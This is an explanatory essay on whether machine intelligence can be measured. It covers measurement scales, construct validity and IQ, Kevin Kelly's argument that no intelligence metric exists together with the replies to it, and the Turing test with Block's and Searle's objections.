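# Is there an accepted measure of machine intelligence, and can progress in AI be measured?

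## What it takes to measure intelligence

Measuring machine intelligence means giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems numbers that track how capable they are. Companies publish such numbers when they release a model, and researchers use them to chart progress. Lawmakers have started to rely on them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, test results help to decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

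Researchers have proposed many measures of machine intelligence, but none is generally accepted. In some, a judge converses with the machine. Others start from a mathematical definition of intelligence, combine the results of many tests into one score, or record the length of the tasks a system can finish. In 2017 the writer Kevin Kelly argued that no metric for intelligence exists at all, and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no clear meaning. Judging that claim requires a few tools, mostly from psychology, where researchers have been trying to measure human intelligence for more than a century.

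### Benchmarks and metrics

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement very broadly as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. By that definition, measuring AI is easy. The usual way is to compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a dataset and a scoring rule become a benchmark only when a community adopts them as its shared framework for comparison.

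ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with the objects in them, is a well-known example. A vision system names what is in photographs it did not see in training, and its score is the share it gets right.

For Kelly's claim, a metric is a rule that assigns a system a number that carries information about some property. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly, for the scoring rule of a benchmark. The ImageNet score is a metric of success on ImageNet. Raji and colleagues reject the much bigger claim that it is also a metric of "visual understanding", arguing that a finite set of examples that somebody chose cannot stand in for vision in general. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws the same distinction, arguing that AI benchmarks, unlike rulers, "indirectly measure abstract constructs for which no definite metric exists".

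Any proposed metric of intelligence raises two questions: which arithmetic operations are meaningful on its numbers, and what property those numbers are meant to measure.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. Temperature is the standard example because people have measured it in several ways.

Suppose someone sorts buckets of water by touch, from coldest to hottest, and numbers them 1, 2 and 3. This is an ordinal scale. The numbers represent only the order, so 1, 5 and 90 would work just as well. Bucket 3 is hotter than bucket 2, but you can't tell from the numbers by how much.

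A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences but the zero is a convention. If water is heated from 10 to 20 degrees and then to 40, the second rise is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 68 and 104, and the second rise (36) is still twice the first (18). The ratio is the same because the conversion between the scales has the form *x′* = *ax* + *b*. Subtracting one reading from another cancels *b*, and dividing one difference by another cancels *a*. Ratios between the readings themselves depend on the scale. 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so it is wrong to say that water at 20 °C is "twice as hot" as water at 10 °C.

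The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it has equal steps and a true zero, absolute zero. Only the unit is arbitrary (*x′* = *ax*), so ratios of temperatures are meaningful. The two buckets are at about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the warmer one is roughly 3.5 percent hotter.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the classification to AI. A place on a leaderboard is ordinal. An interval scale might come from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Training time, energy consumption and the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) are on ratio scales, but they describe what goes into a system and how large it is rather than what it can do.

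| Scale | What one may change freely | Temperature | AI | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Buckets sorted by touch | Leaderboard rank | "Better" |
| Interval | The unit and the zero | Celsius, Fahrenheit | Ability score from a fitted statistical model | "Twice the gain" |
| Ratio | The unit only | Kelvin | Training time, energy use | "Twice as good" |

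As a measure of ability, a benchmark percentage is usually ordinal. A model that goes from 40 to 80 percent has answered twice as many questions correctly, and the count of correct answers is a ratio scale, but the model does not necessarily have twice the ability. With easier questions, the same two versions of the model might have scored 80 and 95.

Averages can mislead when grades are ordinal, meaning that they show only the order of results. Suppose model A earns grades of 2 and 2 on two tests and model B earns 1 and 3, so their averages tie. Renumbering the top grade from 3 to 10 keeps the grades in the same order but raises B's average to 5.5, while A's stays at 2. Stevens noted that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal.

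Claims about the speed of progress require even more of a scale. "Exponential growth" means growth by a constant factor per unit of time, which can only be measured on a scale with a true zero. Scores of 100, 200 and 400 in successive years look like yearly doubling. But if the zero is arbitrary, the same results could be reported as 1,100, 1,200 and 1,400, which do not double each year. The second gain is still twice the first. An interval scale is therefore enough to show that progress is accelerating, but it cannot by itself show that progress is exponential.

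Even an ordinal scale assumes that the systems can be put in order. Perrier raises the case in which one system does better on some tasks and worse on others. Three systems might rank A, B, C on one task; B, C, A on a second; and C, A, B on a third. A then beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no single ranking fits all of these results. Weighting the tasks can still produce a ranking, but the order then depends partly on the weights chosen.

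Statisticians have argued over Stevens's scheme ever since he proposed it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its users ignore both the old criticisms and later advances in data analysis. Stevens acknowledged that psychologists often got useful results from averages his rules forbade. It seems best to treat the scheme as a list of warnings. For example, someone who says "twice as intelligent" needs to explain what zero means on their scale.

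### Construct validity

A test can produce numbers with good statistical properties and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) brought the term into general use. It defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that testers suppose people have and reveal in their test performance. Nobody can observe a construct directly, and no single outcome establishes how much of it a person has.

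Their main example is an imaginary "test X". Students who score high on it tend to have sweatier palms after being told that they failed a psychology exam. The correlation is 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is enough evidence if the test is only used to predict sweating, but not enough to show that it measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam. However, scores on test X also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which would be expected if the test measured ambition. This further evidence is consistent with the anxiety explanation and counts against the ambition one.

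On this view, a test's name is a hypothesis about what its scores measure, and evidence can count for or against it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for language models, where it matters most for abstract labels such as "reasoning". Scores on a valid reasoning benchmark should agree more closely with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on tests of something else, such as memory for facts.

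This may sound circular, since the other tests need validating too. Cronbach and Meehl reply with the history of the thermometer. The idea of temperature began with some things feeling hotter than others. A rising column of mercury does not look like heat, but it roughly agreed with touch, different observers got the same reading from it, and it revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as steady melting points. Physicists eventually worked out a theory of why mercury expands, and by then people no longer used touch to check thermometers.

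Cronbach and Meehl saw a similar start in the intelligence scale of the French psychologist Alfred Binet. Psychologists first valued the scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, but later they trusted it over the teachers. So the lack of an agreed definition at the outset does not prove that a metric is impossible, which weakens one quick argument for Kelly's conclusion. The parallel is limited, however, because intelligence testing has no underlying theory with anything like the authority of the physics of heat.

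### The general factor and IQ

The best-known evidence that human intelligence can be summed up in one number comes from Spearman (1904), *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling apart two tones of nearly the same pitch. All the correlations were positive, including 0.83 between classics and French, 0.70 between classics and mathematics, and 0.51 between mathematics and music. They also followed a pattern that a single shared factor would produce. In modern notation, if subject *i* reflects the factor to degree *gᵢ*, and everything else that affects it is specific to that subject, then the correlation between subjects *i* and *j* is *gᵢ* × *gⱼ*. The product of the classics–mathematics and French–music correlations should therefore equal the product of the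 classics–music and French–mathematics correlations. Spearman's figures give nearly equal products, 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40 and 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42. After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation with the common factor at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. Psychologists now call it the general factor, or *g*.

Spearman's sample was only 33 boys, 22 of whom took music lessons, and he wrote that his result needed far more corroboration before anyone accepted it as a general principle. A century later, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that human abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. The more specific abilities below it improve predictions about people's lives, so *g* summarizes human abilities but leaves out some of the detail.

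Spearman's general factor is also a summary of differences among people. His calculation starts from who outscored whom, so it would find no general factor in a school where every boy got the same marks, however brilliant they all were. A general factor among people also doesn't imply one among machines, because developers can train a machine heavily in one skill and neglect another.

An IQ score also depends on comparison. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people, find where each raw score falls among people of the same age, and convert that position to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone scored higher than about 98 percent of people, not that they are 30 percent more intelligent than average. If everyone became much cleverer and the test makers drew a new sample, the average would still be 100.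 Stevens described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, and saw no need to define zero intelligence. A later version of his table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists "standard scores", which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark, so even on his terms it is doubtful that IQ scores form an interval scale.

This does little harm when comparing people, but it is a serious problem for a machine that outscores everyone, because a rank can show that the machine is ahead of every person on a test but not by how much. On the usual assumption that IQ follows a bell curve, only about one person in eight billion would reach 195, so somewhere around that score there is no one left to rank against.

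### How a language model is made

Most of the systems whose intelligence is now in dispute are large language models, which developers make in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, split into words and pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The model's average error on text it has not seen is its pretraining loss, and a lower loss is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a person or a program) rewards good results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this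 stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from training after the initial stage. A measurement at the end of pretraining can therefore give a different picture of progress from a test of the finished product.

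### When a metric counts as accepted

Anyone can create a metric by stating a rule and applying it. For a metric to be accepted, people must also agree on a definition of the property, different testers must get comparable results, and rivals must use it, including those who score poorly on it. Temperature meets all of these conditions, and even rival laboratories report the same boiling point.

AI testing falls well short on comparability. Perrier describes the field as a sort of Wild West of incomparable results, and Eriksson and colleagues call benchmarks "far from standardised". This is partly because a score reflects the conditions of the test as well as the system. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. A competitor's score from a cheap run of the same test may not measure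 the same thing.

Rival developers have recently begun discussing a shared measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's pretraining losses and argued that pretraining loss should become a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such metric. Kaplan, chief science officer at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development, and he stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

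## Kelly's case that no metric exists

Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017. Audiences at his talks kept asking him whether computers would become so much smarter than people that they would take all the jobs and resources and humans would go extinct. He replied that this scenario rests on five assumptions with no evidence, and he countered each with a "heresy". The first heresy is that intelligence has many dimensions rather than one, which in his view makes the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

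Kelly had already described human thinking as "only one species of thinking" among many possible ones in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015). The 2017 essay added the argument about metrics. It makes several claims, some much better supported than others.

### Ranking animals

Kelly objects to a picture he found in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It shows intelligence as a line with a small animal near one end and a genius near the other, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". Anyone who accepts this picture can easily imagine intelligence rising far beyond the human level.

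Kelly argues that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals from least to most intelligent. He names eight, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such order. Perhaps they all have the same general intelligence, he says, but "we have no measurement, no single metric for that intelligence". Instead there are "many different metrics for many different types of cognition". A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at other kinds of thinking.

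Kelly's remark about many metrics accepts that scientists can measure separate types of cognition. He denies only that the separate measurements add up to one, and he ends the essay by granting that "we might discover a universal metric for intelligence". That is hard to reconcile with "meaningless". People could sensibly say that one day was hotter than another before anyone had a thermometer, so the lack of a metric does not by itself make a comparison meaningless. Kelly needs the claim about many dimensions to reach that conclusion.

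He also relies on a diagram by the biologist David Hillis, who drew the tree of life as a disk with every living species on the rim. All of them have equally long lines of ancestors, so bacteria and cockroaches are "as highly evolved as humans". This is a good argument against ranking species by how evolved they are, but it proves little about intelligence, because species with equally long ancestries can still differ in a measurable ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed.

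### Complexity

Kelly writes that nobody has a working measure of complexity that would settle whether a Boeing 747 is more complex than a cucumber. He argues that it will be very hard to say whether one mind is smarter than another for the same reason.

This is probably the weakest part of the essay, because Kelly assumes that measuring what a mind can do requires measuring how complicated it is. Chess players get ratings from their results, without anyone measuring the complexity of their brains. Kelly's own example of a machine that exceeds people in one dimension is the pocket calculator, "a genius in math", which is far simpler than a brain.

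Kelly later put a related idea in a better form in *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He predicts that intelligence will turn out to be a compound of many "cognitive primitives", such as long-term memory, spatial awareness and logical deduction, just as water, once thought to be an element, turned out to be a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. With ChatGPT's help he drew up a trial table of 49 primitives, and he expects that many more are missing from it.

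He may well be right about that, but something with many parts can still have a single measure. Water is a compound, yet its temperature is one number that summarizes the motion of its molecules. Whether one number can describe intelligence depends on how closely its parts vary together, which a list of the parts does not show.

### Trade-offs

Kelly argues that every design must sacrifice some of one ability to gain more of another: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A mind built to do everything would be like a Swiss Army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. He made the same argument about bodies in *Robot Basketball*, a September 2026 post on The Technium. He has bet the writer Craig Mod that robots will not beat the best human basketball players by 2040. He writes that a machine that only shoots or only sprints is fairly easy to build, but that combining the skills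 "without too many tradeoffs" is hard.

Trade-offs are real, but they limit what a designer can do with a given amount of resources. Suppose she has 10 points to divide between two abilities. She can build a generalist with 5 and 5 or a specialist with 8 and 2, and the specialist wins at its specialty. With 20 points, she could build a generalist with 10 and 10, which beats both earlier machines at both abilities. A new specialist with 18 and 2 would still beat the new generalist at one ability. So a general AI could lose to a different specialized AI on each task and still beat people on all of them.

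Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", and points out that after 200 years of industrial machinery no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This is a forecast about what engineers will build, and it could be true or false whether or not a metric of intelligence exists.

### Growth in inputs and growth in intelligence

The essay's best-known claim is that there is "zero evidence" that intelligence is increasing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it". Kelly takes exponential growth to mean that AI "doubles in power on some regular interval". He says that only the inputs, the resources that go into making AI, are growing that way. He asked many AI experts for contrary evidence. All agreed that they had no metrics for intelligence, and that "it wasn't working that way" in any case. He names only one of them, so it is hard to know how much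 weight their agreement deserves.

Kelly names only one of them, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who helped popularize the idea of a technological "singularity". Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels in a hierarchy, and that each additional level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Because the effort is also growing exponentially, he wrote, "we can expect to add levels linearly". He thought AI was not many levels away from matching the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, and that his forecast of 2029 still looked comfortable.

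If each level takes four times the effort of the last, and effort doubles every year, developers add one level every two years. If level *n* takes *kⁿ* effort, the level reached is the logarithm of the effort to base *k*, so the level rises linearly when effort grows exponentially. Kelly calls this "almost the opposite" of an intelligence explosion.

However, that depends on how much each level adds. If a system at each level can solve twice as many problems as a system one level down, the same history is linear when counted in levels and exponential when counted in problems solved. Deciding which of these counts as intelligence would require a metric.

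The same difficulty limits what Kelly can claim. If there is no metric, nobody has shown that growth is exponential, but it could still be. Yet he denies that AIs are doubling in smartness every three years or even every ten, and denying a doubling requires as good a scale as asserting one. He made the same mistake in The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), written in November 2024, where he says both that we have "no metrics for extra-human intelligence" and that the increase in intelligence "has been very slow". He can defend the claim that exponential growth was unproven, but this leaves open what data on particular abilities might show.

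### Does "smarter" require a single dimension?

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in a 2017 post, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He treated the first heresy as two separate claims. It seemed to him an open question whether machine intelligence has many dimensions. But he rejected the step from many dimensions to "meaningless", which he wrote, "to put it bluntly, is not correct".

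Felten's example was center field, a position in baseball. Playing it well takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Yet every major-league center fielder is far better at the job than he is, because they all beat him by a wide margin at every skill. He argued that one mind can likewise be more intelligent than another "by being superior in every dimension".

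This relation is usually called dominance. For example, three imaginary systems have the following scores for mathematics, vision and memory.

| System | Mathematics | Vision | Memory | Total, equal weights | Total, mathematics doubled | Total, vision doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 18 | 25 |

B beats A at all three abilities, so B ranks higher regardless of which ability matters most. If the three weights are *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃*, B's lead over A is *w₁* + *w₂* + *w₃*, which is positive as long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero.

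A and C tie on equal weights, but A scores higher if mathematics counts double, and C scores higher if vision counts double. A's lead over C is 6*w₁* − 6*w₂*, so their order depends entirely on whether mathematics or vision counts for more. C also overtakes B once vision counts for more than 1.6 times as much as each of the other two.

Establishing dominance also requires only an ordinal scale for each ability, while a weighted total requires a common unit as well. Stretching a scale can change totals, just as it can change averages of ordinal grades. For example, if C's 9 for vision became a 20, C would take the lead on equal weights, but B would still beat A at everything.

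So Felten is right that the inference fails. Even when intelligence has many dimensions, some minds are clearly smarter than others, though other pairs can be ranked only after someone chooses how to weight the dimensions. Felten concluded that machines would pass people gradually, in more and more dimensions.

His reply also has limits. A commenter on the post pointed out that everyone knows the component skills of center field, and asked whether we have "as good a grip on intelligence". If the list of abilities is incomplete, B may only appear to dominate A, because a single missing ability at which A beats B would be enough to end the dominance.

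Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If two evenly matched systems had *n* unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them led on all *n* would be 2 × (½)*ⁿ*. That is one in four for three abilities, one in 512 for ten, and about one in 280 trillion for the 49 in Kelly's table. Real systems are often far from evenly matched, and their abilities may rise together, which would make dominance much more common.

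The standard also gives some odd results when applied strictly. People do not dominate squirrels if the list includes remembering where thousands of acorns are. Most of us would still call people smarter because we give that skill very little weight. Kelly could reply that this comparison is meaningless too, but then his point would no longer be specifically about machines.

### Strange intelligence

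The strongest later version of Kelly's view appears in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are many of both, and a system can do well with some while failing at others.

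They then imagine someone trying to turn all this into a number by sorting mental work into types of task, giving each type a weight, scoring a system on each and combining the results. The formula could include a penalty for gross incompetence, so that one brilliant skill cannot make up for failure at something important. Suppose this "Model X" gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "there will always be a Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. In the example above, Model X might double the weight of mathematics while Model Y doubles the weight of vision, and A and C would change places.

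This argument is better than Kelly's because it does not depend on a gap in current knowledge. It would be just as strong if researchers published a thousand metrics of intelligence, because its claim is that there is no good reason to prefer one of them to the rest.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using human abilities as the standard because that standard keeps moving and favors whatever our species happens to be good at. People stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect, for example, once computers had mastered it. Nobody considers humans less intelligent because they cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

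IQ tests do not solve the problem either. Language models score above the human average on them, but a machine may lack the abilities that go along with a high score in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman skill with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same field. They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant test result is a good guide to a system's general ability.

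They also apply this argument to graphs of exponential progress, which plot intelligence against time. If intelligences cannot be put in a linear order, then whatever is growing on such a graph, "it can't be intelligence".

How much of this argument to accept depends mainly on how much reasonable weightings disagree in practice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel assert that a rival model with a very different result always exists, but they do not test this on real systems. The exact score is surely arbitrary, but the ranking can depend much less on the weights. No weighting puts A ahead of B, and C passes B only if vision counts for more than 1.4 times as much as mathematics. If everyone agreed that vision should not count for that much, they could rank B above C without agreeing on any of the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent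 correlations among different dimensions are weak", and how strongly AI abilities correlate is an empirical question.

A choice of weights can also be reasonable without being the only possible one. Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation, because the price of bread may rise while the price of televisions falls. They weight each price by how much households spend on the item, which makes sense if the aim is to track the cost of living. An employer could likewise weight an AI system's abilities by how much each one matters to the business. The result would be informative, but it would measure the system's value for a purpose rather than its intelligence as such, so the philosophers would be at least partly right.

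### One dimension as a simplification

Others think the dispute matters much less than Kelly supposes. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter issue from July 2025, calls the objection "a quibble". It borrows a joke from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of arguments against superhuman AI. Ships and cranes are larger than people, but the parody argues that no machine can be, because largeness could mean height, weight or volume, and there is "no single accepted measure of largeness".

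On this view, treating intelligence as one-dimensional is "just a simplification". Overall capability is rising, and at some point AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the newsletter defines as the point where nobody can identify any way in which AI is less capable than humans. The exact date may be as hard to find as the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, but the change does eventually happen.

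The joke works because a ship is bigger than a person on every measure, which makes it another case of dominance. It is less useful for comparing a giraffe with a hippopotamus, because the giraffe is taller and the hippopotamus is heavier. The newsletter describes the AI of its day as similarly mixed, drastically superhuman at chess and arithmetic but drastically subhuman at being a useful employee.

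It also admits that people are not smarter than chimpanzees "in literally every way". It then relies on a single ability, the power to reshape the world, which lets humans irrigate deserts and drive a car on the moon. Chimpanzees survive because people let them, whatever they may be better at. That may well be the right ability to look at for someone worried about the dangers of AI. But choosing it gives one ability nearly all the weight, and the choice is based on a particular concern about the future rather than a discovery about intelligence.

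The philosopher Kenny Easwaran helped develop the newsletter's argument but disagrees with part of it. He expects AI systems, however skilled, to keep doing some things that look "incredibly dumb" and are bad for the systems themselves. He does not think this removes the danger. But if he is right, AI will never meet the newsletter's definition of AGI, and any claim that it has become smarter than people will depend on how heavily one weighs its remaining weaknesses.

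### Kelly's later remarks

Kelly has become less certain about how many dimensions intelligence has. In 2017 he asserted that it is not a single dimension. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, published in The Technium in August 2026, he wrote that we don't know what the metric for intelligence is, or whether intelligence is "one dimension or many." If the number of dimensions is unknown, an argument that assumes there are many cannot show that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

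Kelly now hopes that a theory of intelligence will supply what is missing, as a theory of heat eventually did for the builders of steam engines. A metric may be possible before then, since thermometers came before the theory of heat.

Kelly still compares the intelligence of different minds. *Three Modes of Cognition* (The Technium, 2026) divides intelligence into knowledge reasoning, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. It says that AI has plenty of "Knowledge IQ", some "World IQ" and a serious shortage of "Learning IQ". Kelly writes that language models already greatly exceed humans in knowledge. *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, published in The Technium in June 2026, describes them as "superhuman in their grasp of knowledge", though he suspects that making them ever larger will bring diminishing returns.

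None of this contradicts the 2017 essay, in which Kelly also said that machines exceed people "in certain dimensions". One would expect a three-part profile from someone who rejects a single scale. But "greatly" describes the size of the gap as well as the ranking, and Kelly offers no unit for any of his three IQs.

In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, an October 2026 post on The Technium, Kelly writes that the most reliable known way "to make AIs smarter is to make them bigger". He says the computation an AI needs "to deliver a given capability" has halved roughly every eight months, and that with better chips as well, the cost halves every six or seven months. His arithmetic is right if chips double in performance every 24 months, because the two rates add to 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6 halvings per month, or one halving every six months.

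The claim that bigger models are smarter requires only that models can be ranked. The larger model has to be better than the smaller one, either at everything or on some agreed weighting of abilities, but the claim doesn't depend on how much better it is.

The rate in the eight-month figure applies to computation, which is on a ratio scale, so the figure requires only a way to tell when two models are equally good. Suppose a model needs 100 units of computation to score 70 percent on some test, and eight months later another model gets the same score with 50. The computation has halved whether one calls the result "70 percent", "level 3" or anything else. At the same rate, 12.5 units would be enough two years after the first model.

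This works best when "a given capability" means something specific, such as a fixed score on a fixed test. Two models with equal scores in mathematics may differ widely in translation, and the halving time could differ between the two skills. Kelly moves quickly from a given capability to "a model as capable as today's leading LLM", which he expects to run on a personal device within a few years. To be as capable overall, the small model would have to match the large one on every ability, or on a total whose weights somebody must choose.

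The figure also doesn't show that intelligence is doubling. After eight months, a developer with the same computing budget has, in effect, twice as much computation, but computation is an input, and the halving time doesn't measure how much smarter the resulting model would be. Kelly can therefore accept the eight-month figure and still say that nobody has shown exponential growth in intelligence itself. But he cannot consistently talk about making AIs smarter and also hold that "smarter" has no meaning without a single dimension.

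## The Turing test: judging a machine by its conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether a machine could hold a typed conversation so well that people could not tell it from a human being. His proposal, now called the Turing test, is the oldest well-known proposal for judging machine intelligence, and it does not require a list of abilities or weights for them.

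### The imitation game

Turing began with a game for three people. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead him, while the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

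In today's standard version, one witness is a person, the other is a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. An interrogator who cannot tell them apart picks the machine as the human about half the time. A machine therefore passes if interrogators pick it in about 50 percent of games or more, a share called its win rate.

Turing wanted this game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. Kelly later called "smarter than humans" meaningless too, but Turing looked for a related question that an experiment could answer.

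Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* both point out that these figures are part of the forecast, not the test. People often treat them as the pass mark, but if the interrogator is right 70 percent of the time, the machine wins only 30 percent of the time, well below what a pass requires.

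### The case for the test

The interrogator can ask about anything that people can put into words. In Turing's examples, the interrogator requests a sonnet, sets a sum and poses a chess problem. Turing thought the method would suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", while keeping out irrelevant matters such as looks and voice.

The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which began by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like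 Christmas. Turing pointed out that examiners already use oral questioning of this kind to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion".

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen see the test's flexibility as its advantage over benchmarks. Most benchmarks are narrow and fixed, so a high score may come from memorized answers or shortcuts. In a Turing test, an interrogator who notices a weakness can ask more questions about it.

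The test also leaves the weighting of different abilities to the interrogators. Nobody has to decide in advance how much mathematics should count relative to vision, because each interrogator looks for whatever they would take as a sign of intelligence in a person. But interrogators may give weight to things that have little to do with intelligence.

Turing claimed only that success would be evidence of intelligence. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow, inaccurate arithmetic. The test is therefore unfair to minds unlike ours, as critics complain, but this doesn't contradict his claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the evidence from success comes in degrees. Doing well in many long games against skilled interrogators should raise our confidence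 much more than one lucky five-minute chat.

### Passing without intelligence

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass the Turing test and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". Only a finite number of conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and chooses its next reply the same way. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the interrogator types, without working anything out.

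Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His chess is brilliant, but the skill belongs to his opponents. The machine's clever replies likewise belong to the programmers who wrote them. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, which a judge can't determine from any conversation.

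The usual reply is that nobody could build this machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a table covering 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters is far too small to hold such a table, so it must produce its replies in some other way.

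McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, also doubts that the table would be unintelligent. Suppose researchers had a program that modeled a human mind, and a second program worked out all of the first one's replies in advance and stored them in a table. The table would be an "optimized" version of the first program. McDermott argues that anyone who grants the first program mental states should grant them to the table too.

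The size of the table seems to me the better reply for the purposes of measurement.

Block refuted the definition of intelligence as the ability to pass the test, but passing can still be evidence of intelligence in machines that people can build. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ruling out a giant table of stored replies doesn't rule out every other way of faking intelligence.

A related objection is that a machine could converse convincingly without understanding anything. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he sends out replies that convince Chinese speakers outside, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics often reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man,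 rules and notes. Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, found none of the many attempted refutations convincing, though he thought the dispute depended on an empirical question about how much of the mind a purely symbolic model can capture. Still, the room answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, which may be enough for someone who wants to measure what a system can do.

### Human quirks and deception

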